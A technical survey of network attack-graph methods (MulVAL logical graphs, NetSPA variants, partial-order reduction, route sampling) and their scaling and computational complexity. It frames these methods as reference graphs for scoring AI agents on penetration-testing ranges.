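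Attack graphs can still contain cycles under monotonicity. Muñoz-González and colleagues wrote in 2015 that monotonicity results in a graph without any, but their 2016 paper acknowledges that some remain. Deleting an edge because it closes a cycle can remove a route to a privilege the attacker does not yet hold. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) gives an example in which the attacker can enter a cycle at either of two nodes. An edge that returns attackers who entered at one node to a privilege they already hold can be the first way to reach that privilege for attackers who entered at the other.

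Deleting edges can leave a reference graph without steps that an agent takes. Suppose the web server and the file server could also attack each other. An agent might compromise the file server from the internet and then use it to compromise the web server. The graph would lack that second step if someone had deleted the edge from the file server to the web server because the internet offers a more direct way in.

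### Destructive attacks and their causes

Some attacks crash services or end sessions, so a defence of monotonicity has to account for them. Ou and colleagues argue that almost all attacks, including these, result from how the network is configured. At a suitable level of description, a propositional formula (true-or-false statements joined by AND, OR and NOT) can express what each attack requires of the configuration. A modeller who ignores the low-level details of an attack can then treat it as monotonic. Logical graphs can't represent attack conditions that such a formula can't express, but Ou and colleagues report that this has never been a problem in their experience.

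For the database server, the formula is:

attacker is on the internet AND the database has a flaw AND [(the internet reaches the web server AND the web service has a flaw AND the web server reaches the database) OR (the internet reaches the file server AND the file service has a flaw AND the file server reaches the database)]

An administrator can use the formula to identify repairs. Patching the database makes the whole formula false, while patching only the web service leaves the file server half intact. The repairs stay the same even if the attack on the web server also crashes the web service.

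Once the possible steps are fixed, the starting configuration determines whether an attacker can reach the goal, so a formula for this must exist even when steps destroy facts. But finding it could require the search through states that logical graphs are meant to avoid. Leaving out the destructive effects makes the calculation fast. That is reasonable for an administrator who is deciding what to patch, but an evaluator has to judge what an agent could still do after its own earlier steps, and by then a crashed service may have closed a route that the graph still contains.

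## How does MulVAL build a logical attack graph, and how does it scale?

MulVAL (short for "multihost, multistage vulnerability analysis") is a widely used program that relies on monotonicity. It takes a description of a network, works out everything an attacker could gain, and records how each gain was derived. The first version, which Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) presented in *MulVAL*, could only print attack routes separately, and the number of routes grew very large on a real network of 20 machines. Ou and colleagues (2006) solved this by turning the record of derivations into a single graph.

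### Facts and rules

MulVAL takes its input in Datalog, a logic language of facts and if-then rules. For example, the fact `hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80)` means the network lets traffic from the internet reach port 80 on the web server. Other facts list the services running on each host, the user account each service runs under, and the flaws it has. In the 2005 version, a scanner on each host supplied most of these facts, and a public database described what an attacker could gain from each flaw. The administrator entered the owner of each account by hand.

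The rules describe kinds of attack, so a newly published flaw usually needs only a new fact. The original 393 lines of rules could handle 169 of the 202 flaws then catalogued for Red Hat Linux. They did not cover flaws that only leaked or altered data, because the database did not specify which data an attacker could read or change.

One rule covers code execution through a vulnerable network service:

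| Line of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `execCode(Attacker, Host, User) :-` | The attacker can run code on the host with this user's privileges if |
| `networkService(Host, Program, Protocol, Port, User)` | a program on the host runs under that user's account and listens on this port, |
| `vulExists(Host, VulID, Program, remoteExploit, privEscalation)` | the program has a flaw that gives an attacker its privileges over the network, and |
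| `netAccess(Attacker, Host, Protocol, Port)` | the attacker can send traffic to that port. |

Words that start with a capital letter are variables. `Host` can stand for any host, but it has to be the same host in every line. Likewise, `Program` has to be the same for the flaw and the service, and `Port` has to be the same for the service and the attacker's access. If the flawed program listens on port 80, the rule doesn't apply to an attacker who can only reach port 22. `User` is the account the service runs under, and the attacker gains that account. If a web service runs under a limited account, getting root takes another step.

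The service and the flaw are primitive facts, which come from the input, while network access is a derived fact, which MulVAL has to derive using other rules. The attacker may gain this access directly from the internet or through a host compromised earlier.

### From a question to a graph

MulVAL runs its rules in XSB, a version of the programming language Prolog. Prolog works backwards from a question. To find out whether the attacker can run code on a workstation, it looks for rules with that conclusion and then tries to prove each of their conditions. Ordinary Prolog can loop forever on circular rules, such as one that derives A from B and another that derives B from A.

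XSB avoids this through tabling. It stores each question in a table with the answers found so far, and reuses those answers when the same question comes up again. Saha (2008), in *Extending Logical Attack Graphs for Efficient Vulnerability Analysis*, notes that this method uses only the facts needed to answer the question. It reaches the same conclusions about the goal as the repeat-until-stable algorithm of the previous section, but it can skip parts of the network that are irrelevant to the goal.

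To get a graph as well as an answer, Ou and colleagues added an instruction to the end of every rule. When all of a rule's conditions hold, XSB records the rule's name, its conclusion, and the facts that satisfied the conditions. Tabled evaluation finds every answer instead of stopping at the first, so this record, called the trace, contains every way of deriving each fact.

The graph builder then goes through the trace. For each entry it does the following:

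1. Create a node for the rule application.
2. Look up the node for the conclusion, or create one if there is none yet, and draw an edge from it to the rule application.
3. Do the same for each condition, drawing an edge from the rule application to the condition.

Because of the look-ups, each fact has only one node, even if a thousand routes pass through it.

Formally, a logical attack graph is a tuple (*N*ᵣ, *N*ₚ, *N*_d, *E*, *L*, *G*), where

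- *N*ᵣ is the set of rule applications;
- *N*ₚ is the set of primitive facts;
- *N*_d is the set of derived facts;
- *E* ⊆ (*N*ᵣ × (*N*ₚ ∪ *N*_d)) ∪ (*N*_d × *N*ᵣ) is the set of "depends on" edges;
- *L* gives each node its label, which is a fact or the name of a rule;
- *G* ∈ *N*_d is the attacker's goal.

As in the three-server example, a rule application is an AND node, which requires all of its conditions, and a derived fact is an OR node, which requires at least one of its rule applications. Primitive facts have nothing below them. Published drawings use different shapes for these nodes. The 2006 paper uses rectangles for rule applications, while *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols and Modern IT Networks* (Stan, Bitton and colleagues, 2019) uses circles for rule applications and rectangles for primitive facts.

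### A web server, a file server and a workstation

The example in the 2006 paper has a web server that is open to the internet, a file server behind it, and a workstation that uses programs stored on the file server. The goal is root access on the workstation. MulVAL derives seven facts:

| Derived fact | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Attacker can reach the web service | attacker is on the internet AND the internet reaches the web server |
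| 2. Attacker runs code on the web server | fact 1 AND the web service is running AND it has a flaw |
| 3. Attacker can reach a service on the file server | fact 2 AND the web server reaches that service |
| 4. Attacker has root on the file server | fact 3 AND the service is running AND it has a flaw |
| 5. Attacker can change files on the file server | (fact 4 AND root may write to the files) OR (fact 2 AND the web server reaches the file-sharing service AND the sharing settings let it write) |
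| 6. Attacker can change files the workstation uses | fact 5 AND the workstation loads files from the file server |
| 7. Attacker has root on the workstation | fact 6 |

The graph has 26 nodes, including eight rule applications and 11 primitive facts. Only the ability to change files on the file server has two rule applications below it, so there are two routes to the workstation. Patching the file server's flaw closes one route but leaves the one through the sharing settings open, while patching the web service closes both. In 2005, Ou and colleagues secured the network in an earlier version of the example by moving the web pages onto the web server and blocking traffic from there to the internal network. They then ran MulVAL again to confirm that the attacker could no longer get in.

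In the last step, the attacker gets root on the workstation only when somebody there runs an altered program, but the rule has no fact for this condition. Someone in an office will probably run one eventually, but nobody will on a test range without simulated users, so the step would be a false edge in the reference graph.

### Why the graph grows with the square of the number of hosts

The size of the graph depends mainly on how many hosts a single rule involves. The rule for moving from one machine to another involves two, the most of any of MulVAL's original rules. Under this rule, an attacker who can run code on host *H*₁ can reach a port on host *H*₂ if the network lets *H*₁ reach that port.

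For a network of *N* hosts, the proof goes as follows:

1. There are *N* choices for each host variable, so a rule with two of them has at most *N*² combinations of hosts. The other variables, such as ports and accounts, add at most a constant factor *c*.
2. With *R* rules, the number of rule applications, *D*, is therefore at most *R* · *c* · *N*².
3. Each rule application has one conclusion and at most *m* conditions, so the graph has at most (*m* + 1) · *D* edges.
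4. Every fact in the graph is the conclusion or a condition of some rule application, so there are at most (*m* + 1) · *D* facts.
5. Since *R*, *c* and *m* do not depend on *N*, the numbers of nodes and edges are both O(*N*²).

The result requires a fixed set of rules with at most two host variables each, because a rule with *k* host variables can apply in up to *N*ᵏ ways. The number of services, accounts and flaws on each host must also stay within a fixed limit as the network grows.

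Adding more rules of the same kind increases the quadratic bound only by a constant factor. In *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*, Tayouri, Baum and colleagues (2022) counted 26 sets of attack rules in the original MulVAL and 257 with published extensions included. If the new rules also have at most two host variables and a similar number of conditions, the bound becomes about ten times as large.

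Some extensions to MulVAL need a third host. To model attacks on network protocols, Stan and colleagues added a fact type for a machine that relays traffic between two others. If any of 50 hosts could relay traffic between any other two, a single rule would have 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 combinations of hosts. The number may be much smaller in practice, since most machines can't relay each other's traffic, but the proof of quadratic growth no longer applies.

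### Counting the open network

The open network from the state-graph section, with one flaw on each of its *n* hosts, makes the difference concrete. If the hosts can also all reach each other, MulVAL's rules apply as follows:

- *n* times for reaching a host directly from the internet;
- *n*(*n* − 1) times for reaching a host from another host;
- *n* times for exploiting the flaw on a host the attacker can reach.

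The total is *n*² + *n*. There are 2*n* derived facts, since the attacker can reach each host and run code on it. The (*n* + 1)² primitive facts are the attacker's location, the *n* connections from the internet, the *n*(*n* − 1) connections between hosts, and a service and a flaw for each host.

| Hosts | Rule applications | Derived facts | All nodes | States in a state graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
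| 10 | 110 | 20 | 251 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,550 | 100 | 5,251 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 2,000 | 2,005,001 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

Almost all the growth comes from the connections between hosts. An evaluator who only wants to mark what an agent has achieved needs only the derived facts, and there are just 2,000 of them for 1,000 hosts. The rest of the graph shows how the agent could have achieved them.

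MulVAL separates reaching a host from exploiting it, so one exploit step in an agent's log usually corresponds to two rule applications. An evaluator who measures progress by counting nodes should allow for this, or an attack will look about twice as long as it was.

### Running time and the 2006 experiments

Building a graph of size *N*² takes O(*N*² log *N*) time, because each fact look-up in the 2006 version of the graph builder took time proportional to the logarithm of the number of facts stored. Going from 100 hosts to 1,000 would multiply the time by about 150, compared with 100 for quadratic growth. Ou and colleagues expected a custom hash table, with roughly constant look-up time, to remove most of the difference. XSB's pattern matching also slowed somewhat on large inputs.

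They tested the program on simulated networks of up to 1,000 hosts, using a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 with 1 GB of memory. Every host in a network had the same flaws, each in a service on its own port. The networks had four layouts:

- **Fully connected:** every host could reach every other on all ports.
- **Partitioned:** two fully connected halves had a single pair of machines linking them.
- **Ring:** each host could reach only its two neighbours.
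- **Star:** all traffic had to go through one central machine.

The fully connected layout was the slowest, and its running time grew at a rate between *N*² and *N*³. Its trace entries grew quadratically, in line with the proof, and its derived facts grew linearly. In the star, the graph stayed the same size however many hosts the team added, because the only route went from the attacker to the centre and then to the target. *N*² is therefore an upper limit on how graph size grows, and a network with strict firewalls can have a much smaller graph.

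The team also varied the number of flaws per host from 1 to 100 on the fully connected layout. This changed the running time a lot on small networks but less on large ones, where the number of hosts had more effect.

Memory use grew slightly more slowly than *N*², but the fully connected and partitioned networks of 1,000 hosts nearly exhausted the 1 GB available. At a quadratic rate, 10,000 hosts would need about 100 GB, which a large server today can provide. Memory is therefore unlikely to be a reason to reject a logical graph for a test range of a few dozen or a few hundred hosts.

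Ou and colleagues compared MulVAL with Sheyner's state-graph tool on fully connected networks with five flaws per host. The running time of Sheyner's tool grew exponentially as the networks got larger, while MulVAL finished too quickly to show any trend. The comparison was not quite fair, because Sheyner's tool ran on an older Pentium III laptop processor with 256 MB of memory. The slower processor can't explain the exponential growth, since it would multiply every running time by roughly the same factor, but a shortage of memory may have exaggerated the times for the largest networks.

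The 2005 tests timed the reasoning without building the graph. On networks with equal numbers of web servers, file servers and workstations, Ou and colleagues measured 3.85 seconds for 1,000 hosts and 15.8 seconds for 2,000. Doubling the hosts roughly quadrupled the time, consistent with quadratic growth. Collecting the facts took longer than reasoning about them, since scanning just one host took 236 seconds. None of these experiments used a large real network.

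### Cycles

Tabling stops XSB from looping, but the finished graph can still contain cycles. An open network produces many cycles because the attacker can move from any host to any other and back. Cycles make a graph harder to read, and some analysis methods don't allow them, so analysts may be tempted to delete edges until no cycles remain.

The usual method is a depth-first search that starts at the goal, follows the dependencies, and deletes every back edge, meaning an edge that leads to a fact already on the current path. This can remove valid routes. In one of Ou and colleagues' examples, an attacker on the internet can directly reach server B but not server A, the servers can attack each other, and the attacker can reach the goal from either one. Whether the search removes a valid route depends on which server it visits first.

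- If the search visits A first, it continues to B and then deletes the edge that says the attacker can take B from A. This does no harm, since the attacker must already hold B to get to A.
- If the search visits B first, it continues to A and then deletes the edge that says the attacker can take A from B. That was the only way to take A, so the route from the internet through B and A to the goal disappears.

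Ou and colleagues proposed a more careful test for useless edges. For an edge that makes fact *u* depend on fact *v*, the test removes *u* from the graph and checks whether the attacker can still gain *v*. The edge stays if the attacker can; otherwise it is useless, because the attacker needs *u* to get *v* in the first place. Testing every edge takes time up to the square of the graph's size. Since the graph for *N* hosts can itself grow with *N*², the time can grow with *N*⁴, which is 10¹² for 1,000 hosts. Ou and colleagues left this algorithm for future work.

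Even the workstation example shows how easy it is to misjudge an edge. On the file server, root access and the ability to change files can each lead to the other, as in the circular rules of the previous section. Ou and colleagues call the edge that makes root access depend on changing files meaningless because, they argue, the attacker could change the files only if they were already root. But their graph includes another way to change the files, through the sharing settings, so by their own test the edge should stay.

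Saha's solution takes less computation and hides edges instead of deleting them. Primitive facts have length 0, and the length of a rule application is one more than the largest length among its conditions. A derived fact gets the length of the first rule application that established it. Any rule application that depends on its own conclusion is longer than that conclusion, so the program can hide every rule application longer than its conclusion without a separate search. Some of these are valid detours, so the user can restore them.

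An evaluator can leave the cycles in when scoring an agent. A step in the agent's log is possible if its conditions were true at that moment, and checking this does not require following a cycle. Cycles matter more for questions about whole routes, such as how many there are, which can take a lot of computation to answer even on a small graph.

### Faster updates and new rules

Test ranges change often, and regenerating the whole graph after every change wastes time. Saha modified XSB to build the graph during evaluation and to update it when facts change. In tests on networks of 200 hosts, updating the graph after removing one host took at most 0.7% of the time needed to regenerate it. Adding a host took between 9.1% (on a fully connected network) and 60.3% (on a tree). Removal is faster because the program can follow stored dependencies, whereas adding a host requires it to evaluate rules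 again.

Saha also allowed rules with negative conditions, as long as no fact depends on its own negation. The graph can then show why an attacker cannot do something. In one example, an attack works only if a service has not terminated, and a second attack would terminate it. The rules still do not represent the order of events. If the second attack is possible, they treat the service as terminated and rule out the first, even though an attacker could carry out the first attack before the second.

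Most later work on MulVAL has added new kinds of attack. Tayouri and colleagues found 938 publications that mentioned MulVAL by February 2022, of which 38 extended it. The areas covered by these extensions include cloud computing, industrial networks, 3D printers and machine-learning systems. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) uses MulVAL to study attacks that arrive through a software supplier, and *ATAG* (2025) uses it to assess threats to applications built from AI agents.

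The rules still leave large gaps. Tayouri and colleagues compared all the published rules with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the non-profit MITRE. The rules covered 42 of 205 entries, though these tended to be the more commonly used ones:

| Type of behaviour | Entries in ATT&CK | Covered by MulVAL rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 14 | 7 |
| Getting in | 9 | 5 |
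| Moving between hosts | 9 | 3 |
| Exploring a compromised network | 25 | 3 |
| Avoiding detection | 37 | 3 |
| Gathering information before the attack | 10 | 0 |
| Controlling compromised machines remotely | 16 | 0 |

Some of these gaps matter little when administrators use MulVAL for advice, since exploring a network does not by itself give an attacker control of anything. They matter more when scoring an agent, which has to find out what is on the network before it can attack. Most of that exploration has no node in the graph, so an evaluator who marks every unmatched command as irrelevant would penalize the agent for necessary work.

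Writing new rules takes expert work, and researchers have begun to automate the process. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that converts written reports about real attacks into Datalog-style rules. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, Stevanovic and Wachter used language models to help write rules for attacks on websites, and ordinary scanners to supply the facts. They inspected the web rules by hand because the system has no automatic way to check whether a rule is correct.

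The reasoning engine has changed much less than the tools around it. Kansas State University's page for the original project dates from November 2013. cvewatcher's newer open-source project, *MulVAL (as a Service)*, lets other programs send facts to MulVAL over a network and get a graph back, but its developers describe it as research-grade software that may change without warning. Stevanovic and Wachter also kept MulVAL and XSB for the reasoning. Across their 54 tasks, the median time was 24.9 seconds from scan to graph and 2.7 seconds for MulVAL's part.

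## What lies between full state listing and logical graphs?

A logical graph is small because it does not record which facts were true together or the order in which the attacker gained them. Several other designs keep some of this information but require fewer resources than a full state graph. Each merges or omits some details, so some questions about an agent's run cannot be answered from it.

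### One order for independent steps

Two steps are independent if neither enables or blocks the other and both orders lead to the same state. Partial-order reduction keeps only one order of such steps, and each node in the reduced graph still describes the whole network.

On the three-server network, taking the web server and taking the file server are independent. Two of the four routes to the database take both, in opposite orders, so the reduction can drop one of these two routes. If it keeps "web, then file", the arrow from "file" to "web and file" disappears and six arrows remain. All seven states stay because the remaining routes pass through them.

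The open ten-host network shows why the result can still be exponential. If the hosts are numbered and the attacker can take them only in ascending order, each combination can be reached in exactly one way, so the number of transitions falls from 5,120 to 1,023. The number of states is still 1,024, because taking hosts 1 and 4 is a different attack from taking hosts 1 and 5, whatever the order.

A search that only checks whether the goal is reachable can be stricter and take every available step in a fixed order. It then visits 11 states, the same number as the single complete run that is enough under monotonicity. A fixed order no longer keeps the count this low when steps exclude each other. If the attacker can either take control of each of the ten hosts or crash it for good, but not both, there are two outcomes per host and 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰ = 2,047 states. That is far fewer than the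 59,049 in the unreduced graph, but the count still roughly doubles with each added host. Another way to limit the growth is to keep combinations only for the facts that an attack can make false.

An agent may well take steps in an order that the reduced graph omits. If the steps are independent, the evaluator can rearrange them into the order the graph keeps before looking them up. The graph can't show whether the original order affected something outside the model, such as how early the defenders noticed the intrusion.

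### The NetSPA graphs

MIT Lincoln Laboratory took a different approach in NetSPA, which had earlier needed a depth limit to handle 17 hosts. *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues, 2005) describes four types of graph. In three, a node stands for a host that the attacker has taken at some privilege level, and in the fourth it can also stand for a group of hosts. Edges are the flaws the attacker used. NetSPA assumes the worst case, that the attacker will succeed with any flaw within reach.

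The example network has an administrator's machine and three desktops on one open subnet. All four have a flaw that an attacker can exploit from any machine, and the desktops have a second flaw that an attacker can exploit only from the administrator's machine.

**The full graph** has a separate node for each route to a host. For these four hosts, that is 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 nodes, not counting the attacker's own machine. Lippmann and colleagues give a figure of more than three million for ten hosts, and adding up all the levels gives 9,864,100, compared with 1,024 nodes in a state graph. The full graph records the order of every attack, but it is too large to build for a network of realistic size.

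**The host-compromised graph** shows each host once, with one route to it, so the example has four nodes. Building it takes at most on the order of *H*² operations for *H* hosts. An evaluator can use it to check whether an agent could have taken a host, but not whether the agent's route was valid, since the agent may have used a route the graph omits. The program has to rebuild the graph to show whether a patch would keep the attacker out.

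**The predictive graph** keeps enough routes to answer the question about patches. While extending a route, the program adds an attack only if the attacker could not already have used the same flaw against the same host from an earlier point on that route. This is safe under monotonicity because using a flaw later gives the attacker nothing that using it earlier would not. The example shrinks to seven nodes: four for direct attacks on the hosts, and three for attacks on the desktops through the administrator's machine. If somebody patches the first flaw on one desktop, the graph correctly shows that the desktop is still vulnerable through the second.

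Because of this pruning, an evaluator can't assume a step is impossible just because the predictive graph has no edge for it. An agent that takes one desktop and uses it to attack the next makes a valid move, but the graph omits it because the attacker could have taken the second desktop from the start. NetSPA also did not model some attacks that open a firewall, or the theft of passwords for hosts that the attacker can't reach directly from the machine where the passwords are.

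Building a predictive graph takes on the order of *H*² log *H* operations on an open network of *H* hosts, but firewalls can make the graph much larger and slower to build. If a firewall exposes a web server and a database server, with 200 desktops behind them, the graph includes every desktop twice, once below each server, for a total of 402 nodes. With *d* exposed hosts, the graph has *d*(*H* − *d*) nodes for the hosts behind them, or up to 10,000 on a network of 200 hosts.

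A second firewall multiplies the nodes again. In an example from Lippmann and colleagues, the attacker has to compromise 12 hosts in four stages of three, and the predictive graph has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 nodes. With *H* hosts, *L* firewalls and two equal stages behind each firewall, the last stage has (*H*/2*L*)²ᴸ nodes. This number peaks at about *e* to the power *H*/*e*, when each stage has about *e* ≈ 2.7 hosts. For 50 hosts the peak is nearly 100 million nodes, though reaching it would take about nine firewalls in a row. Lippmann and colleagues say most networks have one to three, but even with two, the number of nodes grows with the fourth power of *H*.

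**The node-predictive graph** avoids this by merging hosts into one group if the attacker can take each of them, at the same privilege level, from every host taken so far. The program starts with the largest plausible groups. When it finds a host that can attack some members of a group but not others, it splits the group and rebuilds the affected parts of the graph. The graph of the 12-host network shrinks from 120 nodes to four groups, and that of the network with 200 desktops from 402 nodes to two.

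The program groups hosts by how an attacker can get into them, regardless of where the attacker can go next. It then gives the whole group the combined reach of its members. If a second firewall let only the web server through to the desktops, the web and database servers could still share a group, and the graph would show attacks from that group on the desktops. An evaluator using the graph could not tell that an agent controlling only the database server had no way to reach the desktops.

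Lippmann and colleagues tried NetSPA on three real networks of 200 to 3,400 computers, and each analysis took a few minutes. Vulnerability scanners had typically reported flaws on hundreds of machines, and NetSPA usually narrowed these to fewer than ten to check by hand. The checks found wrong firewall rules and unpatched servers, but also showed that some reported flaws did not exist. In simulations, NetSPA handled more than 40,000 hosts. Some of its efficiency came from grouping hosts that the firewalls treat alike. For two subnets of 200 hosts each, with one open port per host, this can cut the table of which hosts can reach which others from 160,000 entries to 800.

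Ingols, Lippmann and Piwowarski (2006) replaced these designs with the multiple-prerequisite graph, which grows almost linearly on typical networks. Their prototype processed simulated networks of more than 50,000 hosts in under four minutes. On a working network of over 250 hosts, it helped find a previously unknown configuration error.

The patent *Generating a Multiple-Prerequisite Attack Graph* describes three kinds of node. A state node represents the attacker's access to a particular host. It leads to prerequisite nodes, which represent what that access makes possible. These lead to vulnerability instances, each of which is a flaw on a particular port of a particular host. Exploiting the flaw leads to another state node. When a new node would provide the same precondition as an existing one, the program links to the existing node instead.

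This sharing is probably the main reason for the near-linear growth. If two servers can each attack the same 200 desktops, linking every pair separately takes 400 edges. A shared prerequisite takes 202, with two edges leading into it and 200 leading out. On an open network of 1,000 hosts, about 2,000 edges replace the 999,000 connections between pairs of hosts that dominate MulVAL's graph.

Each host still has its own node, so an evaluator can look up individual machines. As in a logical graph, no node represents a combination of hosts. *Scalable Security Model Generation and Analysis Using k-importance Measures* (2013) points out that the number of possible routes through such a graph is still exponential.

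### Thirty identical clients

Grouping identical machines can also shrink a state graph while still recording partial progress. For a subnet of 30 identical clients, each of which the attacker has either taken or not, a full state graph needs 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, combinations. If the clients really are interchangeable, only the number the attacker holds matters, which reduces the combinations to 31 counts, from 0 to 30.

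Counting the clients taken is enough only if swapping any two clients leaves every possible attack, and the goal, unchanged. The clients need the same flaws and the same connections in both directions, and taking any one of them must give the attacker the same things. Stored credentials can easily break this symmetry. If one client holds the password for the file server, knowing that 12 clients are taken no longer determines whether the attacker can log in there. The modeller then has to track that client separately, which gives two states for it (taken or not taken) and 30 possible counts for the rest.

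| Thirty clients | States without grouping | States with valid grouping |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1,073,741,824 | 31 |
| All identical, user privileges before root | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 496 |
| One holds a useful password | 1,073,741,824 | 60 |
| Five hold different useful passwords | 1,073,741,824 | 832 |
| Each holds a different useful password | 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,824 |

The first row applies to 30 clients cloned from one disk image, but only until a set-up script gives each machine its own user with access to something different. Even when the grouping is valid, the graph can't show which clients an agent compromised. The evaluator can still count them, but must check the log to find out whether the agent attacked the same one twice.

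Looser groupings can make graphs easier to read. Jajodia and Noel (2010), in *Advanced Cyber Attack Modeling, Analysis, and Visualization*, use protection domains, which are sets of machines that can connect to one another without restriction. Their tool can show the same attack graph at several levels of detail. Muñoz-González and colleagues cite a method that groups hosts by their observed traffic and, on real networks, can produce a hundred times fewer clusters than hosts. But machines in the same group can have different flaws and passwords, so neither kind of grouping is safe to use in a reference graph without a further check.

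### Searching only for routes to the goal

Another way to reduce the work is to avoid building most of the graph. A goal-directed search looks for steps that could contribute to a chosen goal, as MulVAL's reasoning engine does. *From product recommendation to cyber-attack prediction* (2018) mentions a bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal, and an algorithm that returns a chosen number of top-ranked routes without computing the whole graph.

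*SPEAR* (2025) uses an AI planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A planner can handle actions that make facts false, so it doesn't need to assume monotonicity. *SPEAR* criticizes almost all earlier work for making that assumption. But each plan is only one route, and a few plans don't make a complete graph. An evaluator can use a plan to show that the goal is reachable, but can't mark an agent's step as useless just because none of the plans include it.

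Attack graphs can also be pruned by time. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (Eze, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gives each move a duration and keeps only the places on routes that reach the target within a time budget. It tests this on an office building, an industrial complex and a network of smart devices. An evaluator could in principle use a test's time limit as the budget, but the durations would have to be accurate. Eze and colleagues assigned theirs by judgement, and an AI agent that worked faster than expected could take routes that the graph had dropped.

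Other programs prune nodes by importance. Eze and colleagues cite one that removes 81–98% of the redundant nodes from attack graphs of industrial networks while preserving the critical paths. Such pruning is risky for a reference graph, because an agent may take a route that the designers thought unimportant.

### Sampling routes

In *It Is Time To Steer*, Palma and Angelini (2023) generate routes at random and let analysts use the graph while it is still growing. Its nodes are the attacker's privileges on particular hosts, as in a logical graph. Their program, StatAG, generates each route by taking a random walk through the network, picking a flaw at random wherever several would allow the same move.

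Palma and Angelini measure the error by comparing the sampled routes with all routes on two features: how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the distance is 0.1, the share of routes below any threshold differs by at most ten percentage points between the two sets.

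They ran 6,000 experiments on artificial networks of up to 20 hosts with up to 50 flaws each. These were the largest networks for which they could list every route, and doing so took hundreds of hours. In the first 100 rounds of sampling, the distance for the two features was at most about 0.2. It then fell from 0.15 to 0.05 by round 1,500.

Even when the distance is small, the sample can miss most of the routes. In a second test, the team looked for all routes within a given range of likelihood or damage. By round 250, plain sampling had found only 20% of these routes, although the overall distribution was already fairly close. SteerAG, the team's other program, had found over 98%. It trains a decision tree on the routes found so far to learn which kinds of flaw appear in the routes the analyst wants, then samples mainly those flaws.

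For a network of about 250 devices in a university department, listing every route was impossible, so Palma and Angelini had no full list to compare their sample with. They instead measured stability, meaning how little the distribution changes from one round to the next. Stability was 0.85 at round 500, and they conclude from this that the sample approximates at least 85% of the complete graph. That conclusion does not follow, because a sampler that keeps missing the same rare route can still give very stable results.

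A reference graph needs a guarantee about individual routes instead. If one random walk has probability *p* of following a given route, the chance that *m* independent walks all miss it is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. Getting this below 5% takes about 3/*p* walks. With ten equally likely choices at each of five steps, *p* is 1 in 100,000, so about 300,000 walks are needed. Each further step with ten choices multiplies that number by ten, which makes this method hard to use for testing long attacks.

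*Progressive attack graph* (Palma, Cicimurri and Angelini, 2025) updates the method with weighted sampling, to avoid generating the same routes repeatedly, and a faster approximation of the KS distance. Both changes make the sample converge sooner, but the guarantee is still about distributions.

Baiardi and colleagues (2025) sample differently, by simulating an intelligent attacker thousands of times on a model of the network. Every step in the resulting graph must satisfy its preconditions, and the graph also gives each step's probability. A missing edge means only that the simulated attacker never took that step. A language model may behave quite differently, so the graph may lack its unusual moves, which are the ones an evaluator would most want to look up.

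### Generating states as the agent reaches them

An evaluator with a log of the agent's steps knows which states the agent visited, and so doesn't have to guess which parts of the graph to sample. A program can start from the initial state, apply the logged steps one by one, and compute only the steps available at each point. On the open network of fifty hosts, an agent that takes every host passes through 51 states, with 50 possible next steps at first, then 49, and so on down to none. The program therefore computes 1,275 transitions, out of 2.8 × 10¹⁶ in the full graph.

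This keeps the order of the agent's actions and any facts they destroyed, and it shows whether each step was possible when the agent tried it. Deciding whether a step brought the agent closer to the goal requires a further search from that state. If the remaining steps can destroy facts, that search can again grow exponentially.

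## Which scoring questions stay hard on a small graph?

A logical graph grows at most with the square of the number of hosts, but some questions about it can still take exponential time to answer. If no attacker action removes a fact, a program can quickly check whether an agent can still reach the goal. Counting the remaining routes, or finding the attack with the fewest steps, can be much slower on the same graph.

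Several scoring questions are NP-hard, so no known algorithm answers them quickly in every case. Some counting questions are #P-hard, which is at least as difficult. Both labels describe the worst case, so these questions may still be easy to answer for a particular network.

| Question | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker gain this fact? | Linear in the size of the graph | One run of the marking algorithm finds every such fact |
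| Was this logged step possible? | A look-up | Its conditions were either true at that moment or not |
| Does the goal survive if one flaw disappears? | Linear | Delete the flaw and mark again |
| Could this step belong to an attack with no wasted steps? | NP-complete in general; easy without cycles if each step needs one foothold | The way to the step and the way on from it must not overlap |
| How many routes are there, if each step needs one foothold? | Easy without cycles, #P-hard with them | Without cycles, the counts for earlier hosts add up |
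| What are all the routes? | Exponential | The list itself can be exponentially long |
| What is the cheapest attack on one target, if each step needs one foothold? | Close to linear | It is a shortest path |
| What is the cheapest attack on many targets, or with steps that need several gained facts? | NP-hard | Parts of the attack can share steps |
| How likely is the attacker to reach the goal? | #P-hard | Different branches depend on the same earlier steps |
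| What is the smallest set of repairs that blocks every attack? | NP-hard | Each repair can block many overlapping attacks |

### Ten layers of five hosts

Suppose a test range has 50 hosts in ten layers of five. The attacker starts on the internet and can reach the five hosts in the first layer. Every host can reach all five hosts in the next layer, each host has one flaw, and the goal is one host in the last layer. That makes 5 + 9 × 25 = 230 access edges. MulVAL's rules would give a logical graph of 711 nodes: 280 rule applications, 100 derived facts and 331 primitive facts. A state graph would have about 8.5 × 10¹⁴ states, because the attacker can hold any of 31 combinations of hosts in each layer reached.

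To check whether an attacker can still reach the goal after a repair, an evaluator deletes the repaired flaw and runs the marking algorithm again. Testing all 50 flaws takes 50 runs, and only a patch on the target protects it. Jha, Sheyner and Wing describe the equivalent test for state graphs in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*. It deletes every edge that the repairs rule out, then checks whether a success state is still reachable. This also takes time proportional to the size of the graph, which is impractical with 8.5 × 10¹⁴ states.

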